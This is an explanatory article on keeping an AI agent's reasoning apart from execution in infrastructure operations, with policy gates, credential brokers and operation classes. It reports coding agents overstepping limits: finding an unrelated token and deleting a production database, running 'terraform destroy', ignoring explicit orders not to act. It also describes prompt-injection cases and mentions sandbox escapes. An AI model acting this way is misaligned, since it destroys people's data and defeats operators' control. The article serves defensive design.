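# Separating AI reasoning from execution in operational systems

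## How an AI model comes to act on a live system

Separating reasoning from execution is a way of building AI systems for operations work, which means keeping an organisation's servers, databases and networks running. A language model studies the logs, works out what has gone wrong and proposes a fix. Other software, which the model cannot alter, holds the passwords and permissions, decides whether to allow the fix and, if so, carries it out. In TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution*, Varun Raj, a cloud engineering executive, calls this division a "reasoning-execution boundary". Raj writes that many deployments lack this boundary and run retrieval, decision and action along a single path, with no checkpoint where anyone could review a decision before it takes effect.

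### From text to effect

A model produces only text, so ordinary software has to carry out any action, such as restarting a server. This software, the harness, calls the model and passes the model's output to tools, which are functions that query a database, send a web request or run a command. A model and its harness, working through several steps towards a goal, make up an agent.

Two developer guides, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, describe essentially the same loop. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a web server has stopped responding.

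1. The harness sends the model the engineer's question along with a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call: the name of one tool and a set of arguments. Here it might name a tool called `run_command` and supply the argument `systemctl status nginx`, which reports on the web server program. Nothing has touched the server yet.
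3. The harness parses the call. It extracts the name and the arguments and finds the matching function in its own code.
4. A process (a running program) executes the function. Every process has an identity. On a server this is a user account; at a cloud provider it is whichever account the process's token belongs to. The operating system or cloud service checks that identity, and has no way of telling whether a person or a model composed the command.
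5. The harness adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The output shows that the web server program has crashed, so the model emits a second call, `systemctl restart nginx`, which travels the same route. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. Somebody's code has to run each call, but the loop does not require that code to check whether the call should run. In OpenAI's worked example, the code compares the tool's name with the expected name, parses the arguments and calls the function. This is harmless because the function only returns a horoscope. If a developer builds the same pattern around a shell, the program that runs typed commands on an operating system, any string the model emits becomes a command.

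Anthropic runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time they are reported to the operator's harness. The operator cannot intercept them, but they also don't run on the operator's machines. Most tool traffic, by Anthropic's account, goes through functions that the operator wrote and the operator's software executes, as does nearly everything that matters for production systems.

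Conventional automation also has a kind of harness, but an engineer can read a script beforehand and see every command it might run. An agent has no script that lists its commands in advance. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), the sequence of tool calls "emerges from model inference", and the context for that inference includes retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents.

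### What the process can reach

The privileges of the process that runs an agent's tools are a better guide to what the agent can do than its tool list, at least when one of the tools is a shell. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) audits the source code of agents that people install as complete programs on their own machines. These agents run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. Every internal stage, from the component that assembles the prompt to the one that is supposed to check permissions, has those same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them.

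On an operations engineer's machine, those privileges give an agent access to many credentials. Cloud clients and remote-login programs keep keys and tokens in files under the user's home directory, and any process running as that user can normally open them. Services often receive their database passwords through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system hands to a program when it starts. By default, each program passes a copy of these variables to every program it starts. An agent can also use command-line tools that the engineer has already logged in to. When it runs a cloud provider's client, the client finds its stored token, attaches it to the request and sends it. The request succeeds even though the token never appears in the model's context.

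Even if the prompt contains no credentials, the model may still have access to some through the system. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission. For practical purposes, the model has access to whatever the process can reach.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts the effects of a coding agent's tools into reading files, writing files and executing commands. It treats execution as by far the broadest, since an unrestricted command can contact the network, read secrets or install packages with the user's privileges. Even a command that looks narrow may have broad effects. The paper's example is `pytest`, which runs a project's tests. To do so, it imports the project's own modules and runs whatever code someone has put in them.

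Processes can inherit limits just as they inherit access. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes they can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, and every process that a command starts inherits them.

### Reading a secret, using it, and deciding

Hiding secrets from an AI model helps, but it only prevents the model from reading them. "Access to a credential" can also mean the power to cause a call that uses the secret, or to decide whether that call may go ahead.

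People worry most about an agent's power to read credentials, with some reason. Anyone who reads a token can copy it, and the copy works from any machine until someone revokes the token. If an agent prints a password while debugging, the password also enters the conversation, which the harness sends back to the model at every later step and may write to a log.

An agent can trigger a call without reading the token that authorizes it. If a logged-in cloud client stores a token that permits deleting a database, an agent that can run the client can delete the database. Hiding the token does not reduce the blast radius (everything that one wrong action could damage), which depends on what the token permits.

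As for deciding, in the bare loop the model holds that power by default, because every call it emits runs.

Anthropic has built a system that separates the three. *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox around Claude Code containing a client for git, the version-control system, that holds only a custom credential with limited scope. The client sends its requests to a proxy outside the sandbox, which verifies the credential and checks the request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing changes only to the configured branch. The proxy then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub, where the code is stored. A trusted service that adds a credential to an outgoing call in this way is called a credential broker. A good broker has to do more than hide the secret. Without the branch check, the real token would stay hidden, but the agent could push to any branch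 the token covers.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection makes it much harder to defend letting the model decide, even if the model makes few honest mistakes. Prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads that steers it into following an outsider's instructions. Bouras and colleagues list the places where such text can enter a coding agent: project documentation, instruction files that the harness loads automatically, reusable prompt templates, comments in source code, and the output of commands. Operations work adds other entry points, including the logs that a diagnosing agent has to read. A web server's log routinely records strings chosen by strangers, such as the addresses they request.

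Nothing in the paper's opening example looks like an attack. A tampered test file prints an official-looking note among the test results. According to the note, a signing key has changed and a particular source file needs the new one. The attacker supplied the new key, so if the agent makes the edit and someone accepts it, the attacker can then forge login tokens.

Warning the model about such attacks does make them less likely to succeed. But Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, stresses that a model processes its safety instructions and an attacker's text through the same attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each piece of text to the rest), which has no built-in way to distinguish them. Fokou argues that better training therefore improves the model's judgment but does not narrow the range of actions it can take. Bouras and colleagues make a milder claim, that training and filters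 still leave a probabilistic guess about whether a piece of text is an instruction. An attacker who can keep planting text needs only one wrong guess.

Bouras and colleagues also tested moving the decision to allow an action out of the model. They ran a coding agent 300 times on five Python repair tasks, with instructions planted in five kinds of places. In three baseline set-ups, which either let the tools act on anything within reach or applied a single policy to every agent, the planted action went through in 33 to 47 of 75 runs. This fell to 3 of 75 when the harness checked each tool call against permissions that it kept for each agent outside the model's context. The agent completed 68 of 75 repairs with these checks, compared with 68 to 72 without them. The harness blocks the tool call that follows from a planted instruction, but it does not make the model harder to fool. The tests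 covered code repairs, not live infrastructure, and Bouras and colleagues note that planted text can still lead an agent to misuse a permission it legitimately holds.

### Four older ideas

Most of the separated design comes from earlier computer security work on ordinary programs and staff.

**Least privilege** is the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. The classic statement of the rule dates from 1975 and concerned computers that many people shared. The main reason for the rule was to limit the damage a program could do by accident. It also left fewer programs to audit when someone investigated the misuse of a permission. Under this rule, an AI agent that diagnoses faults by reading logs should not have permission to delete them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate co-written with agencies in the United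 States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls strict adherence to the rule critical and advises organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access.

**The confused deputy** is a component with legitimate permissions that someone tricks into using them on behalf of a person who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) traces the name to a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user typed the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and could not keep them apart. He doubted that checking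 for forbidden file names would help, since someone would have to update the list whenever a sensitive file appeared. An AI agent is in a similar position, because its permissions come from the operator but a stranger's text may choose the target. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a patching agent with broad write access that receives a request to install a security update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the person asking had no authority over the logs.

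**Privilege separation** is for programs that need dangerous permissions to do their job. Least privilege cannot remove those permissions, so an attacker who takes over the program gets them. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login service, into two processes. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic, where attacks arrive, and a small privileged monitor performs the few operations that need special permission. The child sends requests to the monitor, which checks whether each one is permitted at that stage of the login, performs the operation and returns the result. For example, the child can request a digital signature but never receives the signing key. If the child makes a request that is not on the list of permitted operations, the monitor shuts down. In an agent, the model and its harness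 correspond to the child. The analogy is close, but logging someone in takes only a handful of privileged operations, which the designers could write down in a table. Running a company's infrastructure takes many more, and someone has to decide which ones to permit.

**Separation of duties** divides a sensitive task so that no single person can carry it out and conceal it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes it as control AC-5. Under AC-5, organisations identify the duties that need separating and set access permissions to match. NIST's stated aim is to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion". For example, staff who administer access control should not also administer audit. The control was written for people, and applying it to software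 takes some care, because two components that run on the same model and read the same planted text may well make the same mistake, which defeats the purpose of having two.

### The separated design

Recent systems separate reasoning from execution at slightly different points. Fokou treats the whole agent process as untrusted, however well its model has been trained, and puts the validator and the tools that carry out actions in a single trusted process. In *Agentao*, Jin (2026) separates the model's proposals from execution that the host program authorises, and states that the design carries no formal guarantee of safety.

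In its basic form, the design has four parts. The model reads logs and measurements, reasons about them, and submits an action request, a structured proposal that names one permitted operation, its target and its arguments. It has no production credentials, no unrestricted shell and no direct access to the infrastructure API, the interface through which software creates, changes or deletes servers, storage, networks and databases. A policy gate outside the model approves each request, refuses it or sends it to a person, but cannot carry it out. The executor has permission to act, but it carries out only approved requests and cannot approve requests or add steps itself. An audit ledger, which the model cannot alter, keeps an append-only record of requests, decisions and results but cannot stop any action.

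## Why direct access is dangerous: the argument and the incidents

A gate, an executor and a ledger take time to build. A team that gives its agent an administrator's token can skip all three and have the agent repairing servers the same afternoon. The case against doing so is a short argument:

1. A model can make mistakes, and text planted in its input can steer it.
2. If the model has direct authority over a live system, a mistake takes effect as soon as the model emits it.
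3. The damage happens faster than a person can intervene.
4. Instructions in the prompt influence the model but do not enforce anything.
5. Therefore whatever limits the damage has to sit outside the model.

Most of the evidence comes from accidents. Since late 2025, several companies and individual developers have reported agents deleting databases, files or whole environments, and some have published enough detail to test the argument.

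### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted an account on X a day or so later, while the data was still missing, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

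The agent was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the product that customers never see, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token had account-wide scope, so Railway accepted it for any operation on anything in the account, including production.

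The agent then sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. The API required no confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, because Railway kept them in the same place, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

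In Railway's published account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the sequence of events but disputes his claims about the tokens and backups. Crane had written that users could not restrict a Railway token's access and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

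Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not the customer has set any up. The agent's request made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the dashboard, but Railway recovered the database. The company confirmed this to Live Science for its article *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Accounts that end with the three-month-old copy, including Crane's original post, are out of date.

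Railway has also changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups by the same period. The dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion, but the older API endpoint that the agent called deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is a fair claim about instant volume deletion, but an account-wide token still gives access to everything else in the account.

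### The dispute over Kiro

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the tool Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused the outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both the newspaper's report and Amazon's reply.

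Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer running it and gave it the same permissions. A change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers could go ahead without it.

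Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to user error and "not AI". It said the cause was a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and that the same thing could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". The company stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. It also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

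Several employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had caused a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The Financial Times and Amazon accounts of the December event contradict each other less than their tone suggests. The Financial Times describes how the decision to delete the environment was made, and Amazon explains why the system allowed the deletion. Amazon does not say whether Kiro made that decision, but it concedes that an AI tool was involved when it calls it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". Both accounts call for some caution, since the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both versions without choosing between them. AWS responded to the event by making peer review mandatory for production access.

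### Four more deletions

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, Grigorev explains that he had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated every resource as new and began building duplicates. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates and fetched the old state file. Without his noticing, the agent switched to the old file, which listed the live course platform. When the agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time, it described `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler" and ran it. The command deleted the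 database, the network and the servers, along with every automated snapshot Grigorev could see. AWS support found one he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

In July a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal web project. The agent ran a database tool that wipes a scratch copy before working in it, but gave the tool the address of the live database. The tool reset all 22 tables. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

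The September case got more attention. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covered a developer's Reddit post about it, which has since been deleted. The developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror copy of a project on a Windows machine. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, and the script followed them into the working project. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live by the developer's count. The files included part of the project's local version history, and the developer had no current copy anywhere else. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

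The next case, from October, involved a Swedish TV competition show. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season. The backup had failed, so the makers had to re-edit the whole season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

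| Case | Authority the agent held | Trigger | Missing control | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | The engineer's own permissions, broader than intended | Engineers let Kiro make changes; it reportedly chose to delete and recreate an environment | Narrower role; second person's approval | Service back after a reported 13 hours |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Terraform and AWS command-line access to the account holding production | Clean-up of duplicate resources, with the wrong state file | Deletion protection; separate account; independent backups | Full, after 24 hours, from a snapshot AWS found |
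| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide Railway token found on disk | Credential mismatch in staging | Narrower token; delay or confirmation on API deletes | Full, by Railway, after a partial restore from a three-month-old copy |
| Personal web project, July 2026 | Direct access to the live database | Live database given as the scratch copy | Separate test database; read-only access by default | Most data, from backups and other sources |
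| 48,218 files, September 2026 | The developer's own file permissions | Agent's own script followed links out of the old copy | Sandbox; current remote copy | None reported |
| Swedish TV season, October 2026 | Access to the production server | Not reported | Working backup | New edit from raw footage |

### How well the argument holds up

The mistakes in the table happened during routine work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) gathered 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents from public issue trackers and similarly found that the most consequential arose during ordinary tasks, not misuse. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted people's files. Typically, the model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary directory. It then deleted the user's real folder, which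 Sottiaux calls "an honest mistake". This mostly happened when people ran the agent with full access and no sandbox.

Better models presumably make such slips rarer. But Crane was running a model that had been Anthropic's flagship until earlier that month, and the July case involved a newer one.

No attacker is known to have been involved in any of these six cases, so the claim that planted text can steer a model has to rest on other evidence, such as the coding experiment by Bouras and colleagues. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also considers models vulnerable to planted text, and its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

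Attackers can plant instructions for operations agents in logs and alerts. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a cloud provider should record outsiders' strings faithfully, so a more accurate log delivers an attacker's text more reliably. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which crafted requests left misleading entries that led operations agents to compromise their own server clusters. Cleaning the entries before the agents read them blocked those particular attacks.

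A mistake takes effect at once, which follows almost directly from how the loop works. Abdelwahab describes the contract of Railway's API similarly: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs." (A mutation is a request that changes something.) Whether the effect can be undone depends on the system that receives the request. If the same deletion had been made through Railway's dashboard, PocketOS would have had two days to undo it.

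A more defensible version of the claim about speed is that nobody can rely on a person to catch the mistake, sometimes because there is no time and sometimes because the action looks reasonable. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS, and 103 seconds is not long to notice that a clean-up script is running in the wrong folder. But Grigorev was watching, and he had already interrupted the agent once that evening, when the long list of new resources looked wrong to him. Later he read that the agent would run `terraform destroy`, thought it sounded logical and let it go ahead. He had time to object, but he didn't know that the state file had changed.

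An agent that makes a mistake can also make things worse "by taking additional actions based on that first mistake", according to Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, a DevOps engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Abdelwahab goes further and says that agents lack the human instinct to stop and ask for help. The July and September cases only partly support this claim. In both, the agent stopped and told the developer what it had done, and in September it began by telling him to stop and read, but the files were already gone.

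Agents have broken explicit written rules. PocketOS had put safety rules in its project configuration, in addition to those Cursor supplies. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. That case appears in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which holds 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated attacks. Crane also cites a case in which a Cursor agent acknowledged a user's message, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands.

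When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" got a lot of press coverage, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and that they can be sycophantic. The wording of one rule is more informative. As the agent quoted it, the rule prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Read literally, it did not cover the deletion, which was a request to Railway's API and not a git command, although a careful engineer would have applied it to other destructive actions too. PocketOS also had a rule against guessing, which the agent did break. So a written rule can fail because the model disregards it or because its author did not foresee the case.

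These incidents don't show how often written rules fail, because agents that obey their instructions don't make the news. Only a controlled experiment can measure that rate. But system prompts are, as Crane puts it, "advisory, not enforcing," and the argument against direct access requires only that a rule in a prompt can fail while the agent's token still works.

The argument establishes that something outside the model has to limit the damage, but not that it has to be the separated design. A narrower token, a delay on deletions, or a backup in a different account would also do. The NCSC's advice is similarly broad. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, designers should use deterministic safeguards to constrain what a model can do, not just try to keep malicious text away from it. The agency also accepts that some risk will remain.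 If a system cannot tolerate that risk, an NCSC expert says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, it may not be a good use for a language model.

A limit imposed from outside the model must also be secure. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandboxes or got into other organisations' systems, in several cases through an opening that someone had left by accident.

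### Are these just access-control failures?

Amazon's defence of Kiro is also the best objection to the argument. Every control in the table's fourth column predates language models, and any competent administrator would have recommended it for human staff. If an engineer at PocketOS had pasted the same request into a terminal by mistake, Railway would have deleted the volume just as quickly. Fortune (2026) traces the DataTalks.Club deletion to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", and Grigorev blames himself, with some justification, since he overruled Claude's advice to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

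Much of this is right, but it does little harm to the case for separation, because separation is itself a form of access control. The people involved disagree about blame much more than about remedies, and none of them responded only by writing a firmer prompt. Amazon, which blames its engineer, added a review by a second person. Railway, whose spokesperson referred to a "rogue customer AI" (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*), changed its API. Grigorev, who blames himself, no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. They can generate a plan, which he reviews and runs himself. He argues in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command.

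But the objection goes too far if it means the agent made no difference. *The Agent Incident Registry* calls agent failures "system failures", in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority. The easiest way to see what the model contributed is to ask what a conventional script would have done in its place.

When the agent at PocketOS met a credential mismatch, it looked for a way around it, whereas a script would have printed an error and stopped. At DataTalks.Club, the agent turned to `terraform destroy` after failing to delete the duplicates individually. In the September case, the agent wrote its own clean-up script because the existing one could not do the job. In all three cases, the agent improvised the destructive step to get past an obstacle. People want this persistence, since an agent that gives up at the first error isn't much use for repairing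 servers. But it also means that an agent may do something nobody planned after a failed attempt, when ordinary automation tends to stop safely.

This makes forgotten permissions more dangerous. PocketOS's token had far more power than anyone there realised, but a program written to manage domains would have used it only for that. An agent can find such a token and work out another use for it. Standard security advice is to remove excess permissions, but administrators have often put this off because nothing seemed to be using them. Delay is riskier with an agent on the same machine, because the agent might use them.

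Agents also give outsiders another way to interfere with a system. A model might change its actions because of a sentence in a log file, which an ordinary Terraform script does not do.

An autonomous agent can do only what its operator's systems would allow a person with the same credential to do. Whether the data could be recovered in these incidents depended on where the backups were, not on the agent's autonomy. It is also not clear that agents make destructive mistakes more often than people do. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that they do, and the incident reports don't include the figures needed to compare them, such as how many similar tasks agents completed safely or how many databases engineers deleted over the same period.

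The more practical form of the objection is that good permissions would be enough without a gate or an executor. That is probably true for PocketOS, where the agent didn't need access to production volumes and a token limited to domains would have made the deletion impossible. DataTalks.Club is a harder case because Grigorev had asked the agent to delete duplicate resources from an account that also held the live platform, so it needed a credential that could delete. Moving the platform to a separate account would have helped, and he is considering something similar for his new site. Otherwise, someone would have had to decide which resources the credential covered, and the error was in telling the duplicates from the real ones. A check on the particular request could have caught that error. Terraform can list everything a `destroy` command would remove before the command runs. That list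 would have included the course database, and software could have compared it with a list of protected resources and refused the command, regardless of which resources the agent thought were duplicates.

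## Deciding what the model may ask for

Software can compare a `destroy` command with a list of protected resources only if someone has written the list. Before a team builds a gate or an executor, it has to decide which operations the model may request and how closely to check each one.

In a constructed example, an online shop keeps its orders in a database on a 500 GB volume that is 92% full. The data is growing by 6 GB an hour, so the remaining 40 GB will fill in 6 hours 40 minutes. After that, the database cannot save new orders. The shop has an agent that investigates faults, and it might try to read more metrics, enlarge the volume, purge archived records, open the firewall to copy old data to another server, or delete old backups.

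### An inventory from inside the process

The shop's engineers first need to know which of these things the agent can already do. The agent's configuration lists its tools and the rules for using them, but it is a poor guide. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file, and identifies which were possible for three coding agents in 13 configurations. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a Build mode for making changes and a Plan mode that restricts file editing. It could produce the same 537 outcomes in both modes, because Plan mode still had a shell. Gemini CLI could produce only 76 outcomes in its Plan mode, which has no shell, compared with 552 in its other modes.

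In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents and found a related gap. Access checks applied to individual tools rather than to the whole process, so one tool could make a change that another had refused.

It is safer to start from the process itself. An engineer opens a session as the account that runs the agent's tools, on the same machine and with the same environment variables, and looks around. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists four things that an agent may inherit from its surroundings, and they make a reasonable checklist:

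- Credentials, in environment variables, mounted secrets and the files where command-line clients keep their logins. The engineer should ask the issuing service what each one permits, because a token's name proves nothing. PocketOS had created its token for managing domains.
- Execution rights: the programs the account can run, the files it can change and the automated workflows it can start.
- Network access, including internal services that accept any connection from inside the company.
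- Shared state, such as databases and configuration files that other programs will read later.

Add-ons belong in the inventory too. Many agents let people install skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend the agent. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a skill that runs locally often inherits every privilege of its host process.

A list of an agent's permissions will not show what it can do indirectly. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. Permissions that look harmless individually can also be dangerous together. An agent that can edit a deployment script can in effect do whatever the deployment system can do the next time the system runs that script.

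At the shop, the inventory turns up a cloud token that the engineers believed could only read metrics. It can also resize volumes, edit firewall rules and delete backups. A configuration file holds the password of the account that owns the orders database. The agent can therefore do all five things on the list, although its tools are meant for monitoring.

### Four questions about each operation

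Much of what an inventory finds has nothing to do with the agent's job, and the team can simply remove it. Four questions help to sort the rest:

1. Does the operation only read?
2. Can someone undo it, and how fast?
3. How large is its blast radius?
4. Can it weaken the controls themselves?

Reading is usually safe to leave to an agent. Agents on *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a scientific computing platform, read logs and documentation without asking anyone. But it is easy to misjudge whether an operation only reads. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a database query may begin with `SELECT`, the standard command for fetching data, and still call a function that changes something. Reading also becomes riskier if the agent can send what it has read somewhere else. Permission to read the shop's disk metrics should not include permission to read its order records, which contain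 customers' names and addresses.

Whether someone can undo an operation often depends on what has happened since. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent already has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring a saved copy can destroy later work. In their tests, restoring a file always removed the agent's edit, but it also erased any edit another person had made in the meantime. These were small tests on artificial files, but a shop's order database has the same problem on a larger scale. If the agent purged the wrong records and the shop restored last night's backup over the live database, it would lose today's orders. To keep them, engineers would have to restore the backup elsewhere and copy the missing records across, which could take hours.

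There is some disagreement about how to weigh reversibility against blast radius. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes an automatic repair system that combines them in a single score, the rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

Here B is the estimated blast radius of the action, B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions in the same incident, and r is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily someone can undo that type of action. Rolling back a configuration has an r of 0.90, and a restart has an r of 0.10. By default, the system runs an action automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person. A restart with the largest blast radius of any candidate has an RC of 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.1, so a person has to decide. A restart with 40% of the largest blast radius has an RC of 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, so it runs automatically.

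This formula is weak because it lets a small blast radius make up for a complete lack of reversibility. An action that nobody could undo (r = 0) would still run if its blast radius was at most 40% of the largest. And because B_max depends on the other candidates, adding one action with a much larger blast radius makes all the others look safer.

In *Tools Give Models Hands*, the blogger petermccannstrain avoids this by using only the worst score. He rates each tool from 0 to 3 on its scope, on how hard its effects are to undo, and on how late anyone outside the agent would notice them. A single 3 rules out unattended use, and a 2 means that a person has to approve. This is cruder than a formula, but it suits production systems better because a loss that affects only one customer can still be permanent.

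An operation can do well on the first three questions and still be dangerous because it removes a safeguard. Changing a permission and changing it back each take seconds, but in between the agent can do whatever the old setting prevented. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates changes to access and infrastructure as "irreversible and risk-amplifying". On *PegasusAI Studio*, agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders but must always ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permission settings.

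### Four classes

The answers divide operations into four classes.

- **Automatic.** The operation only reads, and what it reads is not sensitive. The gate approves any well-formed request.
- **Checked by rule.** The operation changes something, but the team can reverse a mistake quickly or afford to live with it. The blast radius has a limit that someone can write down and software can test.
- **Approved by a person.** The operation is hard to undo, could affect a lot, or calls for judgement that no rule captures.
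- **Never available.** The operation would destroy the means of recovery or loosen the controls on the agent. The model has no way to request it, and the executor has no permission to carry it out. Staff can still do it themselves, with their own accounts.

If the answers point to different classes, the strictest one applies. The shop's five operations come out as follows.

| Operation | Only reads? | Undo | Blast radius | Weakens controls? | Class |
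|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read disk metrics | Yes | Nothing to undo | None | No | Automatic |
| Enlarge the orders volume | No | Hard to shrink again, but a mistake costs only money | One volume and its bill | No | Checked by rule |
| Purge archived records | No | From a backup, over hours | The shop's order history | No | Approved by a person |
| Change the firewall | No | The rule in seconds, a leak never | Every system behind the firewall | Yes | Approved by a person |
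| Delete backups | No | Impossible | Every later recovery | Yes | Never available |

Enlarging the volume is the least obvious of these. Cloud providers generally let customers enlarge a volume while it is in use but not shrink it, so strictly speaking the shop cannot undo the change. Waghmare and Sufi call such changes "compensable", meaning that a known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost. For these, they suggest asking a person or working within a pre-approved budget. A cap on the volume's size amounts to such a budget. An extra 100 GB would give the shop another 16 hours 40 minutes at the current rate.

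*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing adequate plans by how much authority they need before fine-tuning the permissions for any one of them. When the shop's disk is full, the executor needs permission to resize one disk if it is going to enlarge the volume, but permission to delete the shop's data if it is going to purge records. Purging also might not help in time, because many databases keep the space from deleted rows for their own reuse, and recording the deletions uses more space in the meantime. The shop can let the agent request the larger volume tonight and have someone consider the purge in the morning.

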